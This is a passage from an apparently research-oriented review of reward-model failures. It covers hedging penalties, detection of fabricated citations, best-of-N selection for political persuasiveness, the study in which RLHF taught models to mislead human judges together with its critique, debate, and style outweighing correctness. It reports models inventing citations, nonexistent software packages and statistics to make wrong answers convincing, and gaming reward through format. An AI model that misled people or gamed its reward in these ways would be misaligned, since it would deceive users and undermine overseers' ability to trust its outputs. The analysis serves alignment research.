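| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.182 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.068 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.001 |

The model with the highest correlation also lost more accuracy to a hedge than most of the others. A reward model can therefore use confidence labels somewhat sensibly and still heavily penalize a hedge expressed in words, so one test can't replace the other.

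### Do reward models notice false details?

A reward model may penalise hedging and still detect false details. Failing to detect them is a separate fault, and scoring invented details above true ones would be a third. The evidence that reward models penalise hedging is strong, but it has little bearing on the other two faults.

The factuality scores on RewardBench 2 show that leading reward models can detect many false details. But besides the deliberate errors mentioned earlier, a filter on the questions may inflate those scores. Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to label responses as accurate or inaccurate, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate response from each set of four. They dropped the roughly 30% of questions on which the two models disagreed, which probably included many of the errors that are hardest to spot.

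References are a useful test because a false one can look exactly like a real one. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) took 169 research questions with two answers each and corrupted only the reference list of one answer. They measured how much less often each of four models chose that answer. One model, Skywork-Critic-70B, is a trained reward model that compares responses in words, and the other three are general language models used as judges. None could look up the sources.

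Wrong publication years and titles with shuffled words made all four models less likely to choose the answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping links between references lowered the rate by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was statistically significant for just two models, including Skywork-Critic.

The models were therefore sensitive to some false details, but probably not because they checked whether the references were real. Wrong past years lowered the scores more than future years did, although a future publication date is plainly impossible. Hou and colleagues do not settle how much the scores depend on whether a citation is valid.

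In the same data, human annotators, who could open the sources, were clearly less likely to choose answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. The four models showed no such clear effect.

Experiments on language-model judges suggest the same, though these judges aren't necessarily used as reward models. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) replaced more and more of the facts in answers and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. The judges' scores tracked the amount of corruption less closely than scores from more explicit fact-checking methods.

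### Do they prefer invented details to true ones?

Few experiments test this directly. A good test would give current reward models two versions of the same answer, matched in style and number of details, one with true details and the other with details a language model made up without being told to. The experiment with corrupted references comes closest, and it is evidence against a general preference for falsehood, because corruption made answers less attractive. The RewardBench 2 results also count against it, since a reward model that preferred false details would do worse than guessing.

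Fake authority may still help some wrong answers. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added unwarranted claims of authority to wrong answers and asked language models to judge them. Reasoning models were more easily swayed on factual questions than on questions of preference. On one preference dataset, the added authority improved accuracy by 8%, possibly because it prompted the judge to check the claim. This experiment, too, tested judges rather than trained reward models.

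But fabrication can spread even if the reward model doesn't score falsehoods above truths. When the true detail is rare in the base model's distribution, the model's realistic options are to invent one, leave it out or admit doubt. A reward model that gives detail high scores and can't check it will then favour the invention, as in the birthday example and the earlier clinical note with its invented readings. For tilting, it therefore matters most how the reward model scores an invented detail against an omission or an admission of doubt, and the tests of false references don't compare these.

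### Is citation fabrication a result of reward?

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs that models fabricate citations because a reward favours fabrication. Naboulsi put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to twelve open models from four stages of training in three families. Some questions had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had none.

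On questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in pretrained models to 56.7% in the final versions. Part of the increase comes from the final models citing sources more often, in 76% to 84% of their responses compared with 5% to 21% for the pretrained models.

Most of the rise happened during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and no reward model is involved. After that stage, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the pretrained models. They reached 17 times after preference training and stayed there in the final stage. As with sycophancy, rewards may still have influenced the models indirectly through the example answers. But if reward were the main cause, more of the increase would probably have come from the later stages.

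The prompt also had a large effect. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate of the models trained beyond pretraining rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning citations raised it only to about 45%, so length explains at most part of the rise. Reward hacking would lead to this result, but so would ordinary instruction-following, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply citations even if it has to make them up.

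Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number, and not whether the sources existed. It preferred the final model's response to the pretrained model's in about 86% of pairs, mostly because the final model cited more. This shows that an evaluator that doesn't check whether sources exist would reward the behaviour, but nobody uses this preference model to train language models. Real reward models may not favour answers with more citations. In a separate set of 12,249 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that Skywork-Critic was less likely to choose an answer with more citations, after controlling for length and other features.

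Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training. In another test, a simple classifier was trained on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B. Given one fabricated and one real citation from the model, it would pick out the fabrication about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. So language models may contain usable information about which citations are fake, but a reward model probably won't learn to use it from general training in truthfulness.

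### How common is confident fabrication in finished models?

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests, nearly all of them impossible to fulfil as written. Some asked for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others named a software package that doesn't exist. The models produced code with no basis in reality in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. In most of the remaining cases they found a sound alternative, such as correcting a misspelled name.

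The models gave no warning in 66% of the fabrications, and in another 19% they fabricated after saying that something might be wrong. When asked for help with an invented JavaScript package, dotenv-vault-lite, 16 of the 17 models went along with the request, and the largest supplied installation commands, configuration options and a security tip. Attackers can register invented package names like this one and wait for developers to install them.

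The split between confident and hedged fabrication is approximate, because the automatic judge agreed with human labels on this distinction for only 67% of the responses checked. The three most reliable models included a warning in 29% of their fabrications, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. Larger model size reduced fabrication much less for invented packages than for impossible algorithms. Even models with at least 80 billion parameters fabricated 85% of the time on nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

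These figures show that confident fabrication is common in finished open models, at least on requests designed to provoke it. Dasu and colleagues did not test whether reward caused it. They compared released models with different training histories and never varied or measured the reward.

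## Does selecting for persuasiveness bring in falsehoods?

Selecting for persuasiveness can bring in falsehoods even if they are no more persuasive than truths. In the most direct experiment, choosing the reply that a reward model predicted would be most persuasive made open models more convincing and slightly less accurate. A better-known experiment is weaker evidence than it seemed that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, because neither the language model nor the reward model in its main task had the information needed to get the answers right.

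### Picking the most persuasive reply

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with adults in the UK. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted seven turns on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

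The reward model was GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. Given a conversation up to some point, it predicted how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In the second experiment, the language model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The third experiment used 20 candidates.

This applies best-of-N at every turn, so the effect builds up. One round of best-of-12 has a KL divergence of at most 1.57 from the base distribution. Seven rounds can reach about 11, which is more than a single best-of-8,192 selection can.

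The paper calls a model "Base" if it has had no training in persuasion, even if it has had other training after pretraining. The open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, had already learned to chat from 100,000 ordinary conversations. The commercial models, which the paper calls frontier models, were the versions their developers had released.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the open models on about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's minds more than expected. The table shows how selection and fine-tuning changed the results; "n.s." means the change was not statistically significant.

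| Method and models | Persuasion (points) | Checkable claims per conversation | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, open models | +2.32 | +1.15 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning, open models | +0.26 (n.s.) | +0.42 | +4.89 |
| Selection, frontier models, experiment 2 | −0.08 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) | −1.20 (n.s.) |
| Selection, frontier models, experiment 3 | +0.80 | +0.32 (n.s.) | −0.30 (n.s.) |

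A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers.

Without selection, the open models moved people by 7.3 points, so selection made them about a third more persuasive. Selection raised the smaller Llama model's effect from 5.9 points to 9.0, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

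The fall in accuracy was much smaller and is harder to interpret. The accuracy figures leave out conversations with no checkable claims, which were about a quarter of the total. Selection led to more claims, so it probably changed which conversations the figures cover. Part of the 2.22-point fall may therefore come from comparing different kinds of conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that the methods that increased persuasiveness also systematically decreased accuracy. The evidence that selection by a reward model does this comes from the open models. In the third experiment, selection made frontier models more persuasive without clearly changing their accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of 1.08 points to a rise of 0.47, so a fall as large as the one in the open models is unlikely.

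### Why did selection do less to frontier models?

The researchers suggest that frontier models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to select from. If predicted persuasiveness follows a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 12 replies averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest-scoring of 20 averages 1.87. Going from 12 candidates to 20 increases the expected gain in score by only about 15%, while halving the standard deviation cuts the gain in half. Less varied candidates would also limit how much selection could change accuracy.

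The experiments may understate the effect of selection. Each conversation used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting evidence, and all the candidates in that conversation followed it. The reward model could pick a more persuasive story, but it couldn't switch to evidence when that would have worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues expect selection across strategies to have a larger effect.

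Although the researchers chose the fine-tuning examples for persuasiveness, fine-tuning may have made the open models more accurate by teaching them to imitate GPT-4o. The researchers excluded conversations with the weaker models, and many of the remaining ones were with GPT-4o, which was more accurate than either Llama model.

Selection increased persuasiveness about as much in the fine-tuned models as in the others. If its effect on accuracy was also the same, a model with both fine-tuning and selection would be more persuasive and about 2.7 points more accurate than one with neither. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore doesn't have to leave a model less accurate than it was originally, if developers also improve the distribution they select from.

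### Are the falsehoods a cause of persuasion or a by-product?

Selecting for persuasiveness could increase falsehoods because they persuade people better than truths do, or because a model that makes more claims also makes more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the strategy built on facts and evidence was the most persuasive.

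The researchers also instructed the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. This raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points, from about 25% under a prompt that asked only for facts and evidence to about 27%. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that falsehoods persuade better, but the test was weak. The share of inaccurate claims changed so little that the experiment can't show what would happen if a model lied much more.

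A second analysis compared all the experimental conditions, using both the total number of claims and the number that were inaccurate. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with an average of 0.31 points more persuasion. For an inaccurate claim, the gain was 0.30 points smaller, or almost zero. Inaccurate claims did not increase persuasion in any of the experiments once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

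This evidence is also imperfect because the conditions differed in other ways. In the first experiment, for example, the smallest models were among both the least accurate and the least persuasive, so inaccurate claims could look unpersuasive simply because weak models made more of them.

*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, the UK government institute where several of the researchers work, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they make more claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o fits this pattern. With the prompt that asked for facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. With the other prompts, it made fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate. That is roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two.

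The prompt may also have contributed, because its instructions were to focus on information the user was unlikely to know and to cite specific studies. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretrained models are most likely to get obscure facts like these wrong.

Fine-tuning raised both the number of claims and the share that were accurate, so more claims don't always mean lower accuracy. Whether extra claims introduce falsehoods depends on what the model has learned and which facts it includes.

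### How a by-product still becomes more common

Tilting makes falsehoods more common if replies that contain them tend to have higher weights, as the covariance condition requires. This holds whether or not the falsehoods cause the persuasion.

Suppose a reward model gives *a* points for each claim in a reply and deducts *b* points for each false one. If a reply has n claims, of which f are false, its reward is a·n − b·f. The covariance between the number of false claims and the reward is then

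Cov(f, a·n − b·f) = a · Cov(f, n) − b · Var(f)

Under a weak tilt, the average number of false claims rises when this is positive, which means that

b/a < Cov(f, n) / Var(f)

Even a reward model that penalises falsehoods can therefore make them more common, if replies with more claims tend to contain more false ones.

The next table gives an invented example with three kinds of reply. In the first tilted column, every claim earns 0.3 points, whether true or false. In the second, only true claims earn points.

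| Reply | Claims | False claims | Base | β = 1, all claims earn reward | β = 1, only true claims earn reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 2 | 0 | 50% | 16.6% | 27.6% |
| Fuller | 5 | 1 | 35% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Dense | 10 | 3 | 15% | 54.9% | 37.1% |
| Average number of false claims | | | 0.80 | 1.93 | 1.47 |
| Share of all claims that are false | | | 18.8% | 26.7% | 24.3% |

When only true claims earn reward, the average number of false claims still rises by more than 80%. The dense reply contains seven true claims, more than any other reply, but also three false ones, so rewarding true claims also favors those false ones. A weak tilt would reduce the number of false claims only if the deduction for each false claim were more than about 2.7 times the reward for a claim.

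The estimates from the third experiment give a deduction of about 0.97 times the reward (0.30 against 0.31), close to the last column. These estimates describe people's responses, not the reward model's scores. But in this example, even a reward model that had learned people's responses perfectly would still select more falsehoods.

Whether falsehoods make a reply persuasive or are only a by-product affects how much persuasiveness would be lost by removing them. If they add nothing to persuasion, a system could delete them and lose little. If they are the reason a reply works, correcting them would make it less persuasive, and a reward model for persuasiveness would score the accurate version lower.

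### Does ordinary training teach models to mislead people?

Hackenburg and colleagues set out to make models persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether models learn to pass off wrong answers as right when developers want only correct ones.

The paper distinguishes three rewards:

- the oracle reward, the paper's name for the true reward, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise
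- the human reward, which is whether a person with limited time judges the answer to be correct
- the training reward, which is the proxy for that person's judgement

Training can raise the human reward without the oracle reward if people and the proxy have the same blind spots.

One of the two tasks used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers.

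The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. The training reward depended only on the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people judged programs mainly by writing a few simple tests. This proxy correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's judgements.

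The researchers fine-tuned two open 7-billion-parameter models to imitate example answers, then used PPO to train them on these rewards. They paid 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

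| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Errors in people's judgements | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column shows the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rate's rise can't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

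The model invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics on how much open access would add to the British and American economies, and a judge said the figures showed that the answer was right. On the programming task, the model's wrong programs were harder to read after training and more often passed every test the judges wrote.

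Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The judges spent about as much time on the model's outputs from after training as on those from before, and most judges made more errors on the later ones. When the researchers trained a model on the oracle reward instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests the proxy rewards caused the problem, though it doesn't show that they were typical of those developers use.

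### Problems with the question-answering experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they consider major bugs in the code. The training code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, without any of the passage.

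The language model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so learning to argue more convincingly was one of the few ways to earn more reward. Chandna and colleagues first reran the experiment with the general reward model in roughly its original form. The proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. But the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model chose B for 88.5% of questions, which suggests it had learned little about using the passages.

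They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy reward also rose. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the passage information again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall.

Comparing these last two runs gives good evidence that access to the passage caused most of the improvement in accuracy. But lack of access doesn't fully explain the original result, because accuracy no longer fell even without the passage. The newer model or the added reasoning must also have made some difference, and the critics didn't test these changes separately.

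In the last run, the proxy reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance. Chandna and colleagues don't count this as reward hacking because they require accuracy to fall. But human approval could still rise in such a run without a matching rise in correctness, which is what concerned Wen and colleagues. Testing this would require human judges, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study.

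They also didn't rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. That reward model lacked the same information, so the rise isn't reliable evidence about training with a well-informed reward model either. On the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. They didn't retrain the programming model, so it is unclear how much of that result would remain if these problems were fixed.

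Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model, because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer and because judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full passage either. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They still describe the effect as unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

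The reply makes a reasonable case for studying reward models that have too little information, since real ones often can't check what they score, but it is a less convincing defence of the original claim. The paper presents its training as standard practice and doesn't mention that the code shortened the passages or hid them from the reward model. The human judges had the passage, so the proxy had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate.

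Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They dispute how much this experiment shows about the size of the effect in ordinary training.

### Can accuracy improve while the remaining errors become more convincing?

Selecting for persuasiveness can bring in falsehoods, which is why the missing human study matters. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 40% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones are convincing. People approve an answer if it is convincing. A reward model that can't check the facts gives 1 point for a convincing answer. One that can check them also gives 1 point for a correct answer.

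| Distribution | Correct answers | Wrong answers that are convincing | Convincing wrong answers, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| β = 2, uninformed reward model | 50% | 83% | 42% |
| β = 2, informed reward model | 88% | 83% | 10% |

The uninformed reward model leaves accuracy unchanged and makes wrong answers much more convincing, which resembles the original result. The informed reward model greatly improves accuracy, but the remaining errors are just as convincing as those under the uninformed model. This is because its reward for correctness changes the odds of a right answer relative to a wrong one, but not the relative odds of two wrong answers.

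The corrected experiment could therefore have produced a model that was right far more often but harder to catch when wrong. People would still be better off overall in this example, because the share of answers that mislead them falls from 20% to 10%. But someone who relied on spotting unconvincing answers would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### What does an opponent change?

In an earlier experiment, selecting for persuasiveness helped people find the truth. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used questions from QuALITY. Two language models read the passage and argued for opposite answers before a judge who couldn't read it. The judge could see which of the models' quotations matched the text exactly.

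In one study, debate raised the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by selecting arguments that a judge was likely to favour, without checking them against the correct answers, and judges then became better at identifying the right answer.

Selecting for persuasiveness also strengthens the debater with the wrong answer. But the judge hears both sides, so the judge's accuracy depends on how much stronger one argument is than the other. Suppose the judge's log-odds of choosing the right answer equal the strength of the argument for it minus the strength of the argument against it. If selection raises the strength of the right answer's argument from 1.0 to 2.5 and the wrong answer's from 0.5 to 1.5, the difference grows from 0.5 to 1.0, and the judge's accuracy rises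 from 62% to 73%. If the judge heard only the argument for the wrong answer, the same selection would raise the chance of accepting that answer from 62% to 82%.

Debate helps here because selecting for persuasiveness benefits the correct side more. If it benefited the wrong side more, the judge would become less accurate as debaters became more persuasive. The correct side had an advantage because its debater could quote real evidence from the passage and point out where the other side had misread it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward model received no opposing argument and had no way to check a quotation.

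An opponent can increase *b*, the penalty for each false claim in the earlier formula. A false statistic that would otherwise strengthen an argument weakens it once the other side exposes it. The models in the political experiments argued for one assigned position, and only the participant could object. A participant who didn't know the subject had little chance of noticing an inaccurate claim among 25.

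But an opponent can only expose falsehoods it can detect. If Wen and colleagues had used two debaters that had read the same shortened passages, neither would usually have known which answer was right. Political questions often have no single correct answer and no agreed text to settle them. An opponent could still challenge false claims about them, but we can't tell from the QuALITY results how often it would succeed or whether people would believe it.

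## Can an approved style earn reward for poor or harmful content?

Reward models often score a wrong answer above a correct one when the wrong answer is longer and better formatted. On a 2024 benchmark, a leading reward model scored below chance for this reason. The same model nearly always rejected openly dangerous instructions, regardless of formatting, so there is much less evidence that style gets dangerous content approved.

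### How style can change what tilting selects

A reward model can respond to style in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- It can reward a style, which means that it scores a polished response above a plain one with the same content.
- It can let a style outweigh an error that it notices, so that a polished wrong answer beats a plain correct one.
- It can let a style hide a harm, which means that it marks harmful content down in a plain response but not in a polished one.

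These have very different effects under tilting. Suppose a model's answers are 60% plain and correct, 10% polished and correct, 10% plain and wrong, and 20% polished and wrong. The next table shows the share of wrong answers under three invented reward models.

| Reward model | Base | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards polish: 2 points for correctness, 1 for polish | 30% | 9.1% | 0.4% |
| Lets polish outweigh errors: 1 point for correctness, 2 for polish | 30% | 30.2% | 8.9% |
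| Lets polish hide errors: 2 points for polish, 1 for correctness in plain answers only | 30% | 40.0% | 60.7% |

When polish and correctness earn separate points, the earlier formula for false claims applies. Here, a weak tilt makes errors more common only if polish earns more than about 1.9 times as many points as correctness. Even then, a strong tilt makes errors less common again, because a polished correct answer scores highest.

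This depends on the base model producing some polished correct answers. If all of its correct answers were plain, the second reward model would raise the share of wrong answers to 85% at β = 3. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a model that earned reward for using the right format while failing to solve the problem. A model can easily learn to do this when correct answers are rare.

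If polish hides errors, no tilt strength solves the problem. As the tilt gets stronger, the share of wrong answers approaches two-thirds, which is their share among polished answers in the base distribution.

### Which styles do reward models reward?

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to isolate style, exaggerating one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They tested four reward models and three language-model judges, and asked three people to compare each of 100 response pairs per feature.

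The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and the preferred response averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

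Vagueness comes closest to poor content. In one example, a specific explanation of how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes becomes a list of general benefits. But the researchers didn't set out to make either version false, so although the experiment shows that reward models reward certain styles, it can't show that those styles outweigh errors.

One possible explanation is the preference data. In a sample of the data used to train these reward models, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other response had none. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward difference of 0.64, and a tilt at β = 4 would multiply the odds of a list by 13. Some of those responses were probably better in other ways, but a reward model can easily learn to reward the list itself.

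### Does style outweigh errors?

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tested this by preparing a right and a wrong response to each prompt, each in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The reward model compares every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one, which makes nine pairs.

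"Easy" accuracy is measured on pairs where the right response has the more elaborate style. In "Normal" pairs the styles match, and in "Hard" pairs the wrong response is more elaborate. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table combines results from Liu and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, and *Patterning in Practice*. For the last of these, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on a widely used open preference dataset.

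| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by Wang and colleagues (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The model in the first row had the best average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested. The later Skywork models did much better on Hard pairs, though Land and Bikel's doubts about the last model's training data apply here too. The second row shows that the problem persists when developers use common open data. When Wang and colleagues gave some training pairs more weight, Hard accuracy rose to 56.6% and Easy accuracy fell to 73.6%, while Normal accuracy barely changed. Their reward model relied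 less on style but was no better at spotting errors.

The overall scores hide large differences between subjects. These are the results for the model in the first row:

| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, with factual errors inserted | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
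| Dangerous requests | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |

The chat results show most clearly that style can outweigh an error. When the two responses matched in style, the reward model picked the correct one in 80% of pairs, so it could usually detect the mistake. When the wrong response was more elaborate, it picked the correct one only a third of the time. In code, it could barely detect the errors, so its choices depended on style.

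The reward for accuracy can be small. In one example, a different reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong version's score by 0.19, to 4.66.

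Hard accuracy measures more than style. The concise chat responses averaged 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones averaged 489, and a full answer with one wrong fact may be more useful than a one-line summary. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about formatting. It used 500 pairs of responses, written with the same content with and without Markdown, to find features inside reward models that respond to the markup. Suppressing ten of these features raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, so formatting had caused some of the wrong choices.

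Language-model judges also seem to give tone more weight than accuracy. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's responses and had a judge compare each version with the same rival model. Changing one important fact in every response lowered the score by 13%. Making the responses sarcastic, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged, lowered it by 96%. The comparison is somewhat unequal because sarcasm affects the whole response, while the error affects only one claim.

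Some evidence suggests that this also carries over to trained models. Liu and colleagues compared four language models, each trained with PPO using a different reward model. The language models whose reward models had higher Hard accuracy in chat depended less on style for their own benchmark scores. Four models are too few to show how strong the relationship is.

### Does style hide harm?

The last row of the table above is evidence that an approved style does not earn reward for harmful content, at least when the danger is obvious. The harmful responses in that test came from a model without safety training, and they openly explained how to do things like rob a bank. Headings and bullet points made almost no difference to how often the reward model rejected them.

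Weaker reward models did fail. One trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena chose the refusal in only 8.3% of Hard pairs. But it also chose the refusal in just 45.5% of pairs with matching styles, so it didn't favour refusals even when style gave no advantage. Another model, trained directly on the Nectar preference dataset, chose the refusal in 84.5% of pairs with matching styles but only 39.4% of Hard pairs, so an elaborate style often outweighed its preference for refusals.

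Neither case shows that style hid the harm. Testing this would require comparing how well a reward model separates harmful from harmless responses when both are plain and when both are polished. Lower accuracy on the polished pairs would be evidence that style hides harm. RM-Bench includes both kinds of pair, but its Normal accuracy averages them. The closest evidence comes from the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, in which crowdworkers missed more factual errors in texts with an authoritative tone. An equivalent test for reward models would need harms harder to spot than instructions for a robbery.

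### Newer reward models can penalise length too much

Fein and colleagues tested whether length changes how often a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each school mathematics problem 100 times, then picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words) per problem. Llama then rewrote the correct solutions to average 477 words. The table shows how often the original and lengthened correct solutions beat the wrong ones.

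| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, shows the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It did no better than chance when the solutions were about equally long, so its 83.7% has little to do with correctness. The four newer models are biased toward shorter solutions. They still preferred the long correct solution more than half the time, but the AllenAI model chose the shorter wrong solution 44% of the time, compared with 19% when the correct solution was also short.

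Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the models with versions trained on uncurated data. The test also had no long wrong solutions, so it can't show whether the newer models deduct points for length or are worse at recognising correct solutions when they are long.

On RewardBench 2, all four newer models still gave higher rewards to longer responses overall, with correlations between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Those figures pool different prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers. Tilting compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within a prompt matters more. In a test with 64 responses to each of a set of general prompts, that correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward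 models.

### Do reward models favour one language model's way of writing?

Reward models may also respond to styles that are harder to name than length or formatting. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a text is of a particular language model m. They first took the log-probability that m gives to response y, divided by the response's length in bytes:

s_m(x,y) = log P_m(y|x) / bytes(y)

Common phrases score high under every model. To remove this effect, they subtracted the median score from nine other language models:

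Δs_m(x,y) = s_m(x,y) − median of the other models' scores

A high Δs_m means that the text is unusually predictable for m compared with the other models. The researchers correlated Δs_m with the reward on 4,800 responses written by 24 language models. A positive correlation means that the reward model tends to give higher scores to text typical of m.

The correlations were weak on average, between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value for the five reward models. But each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some individual language models. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with style, which is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases.

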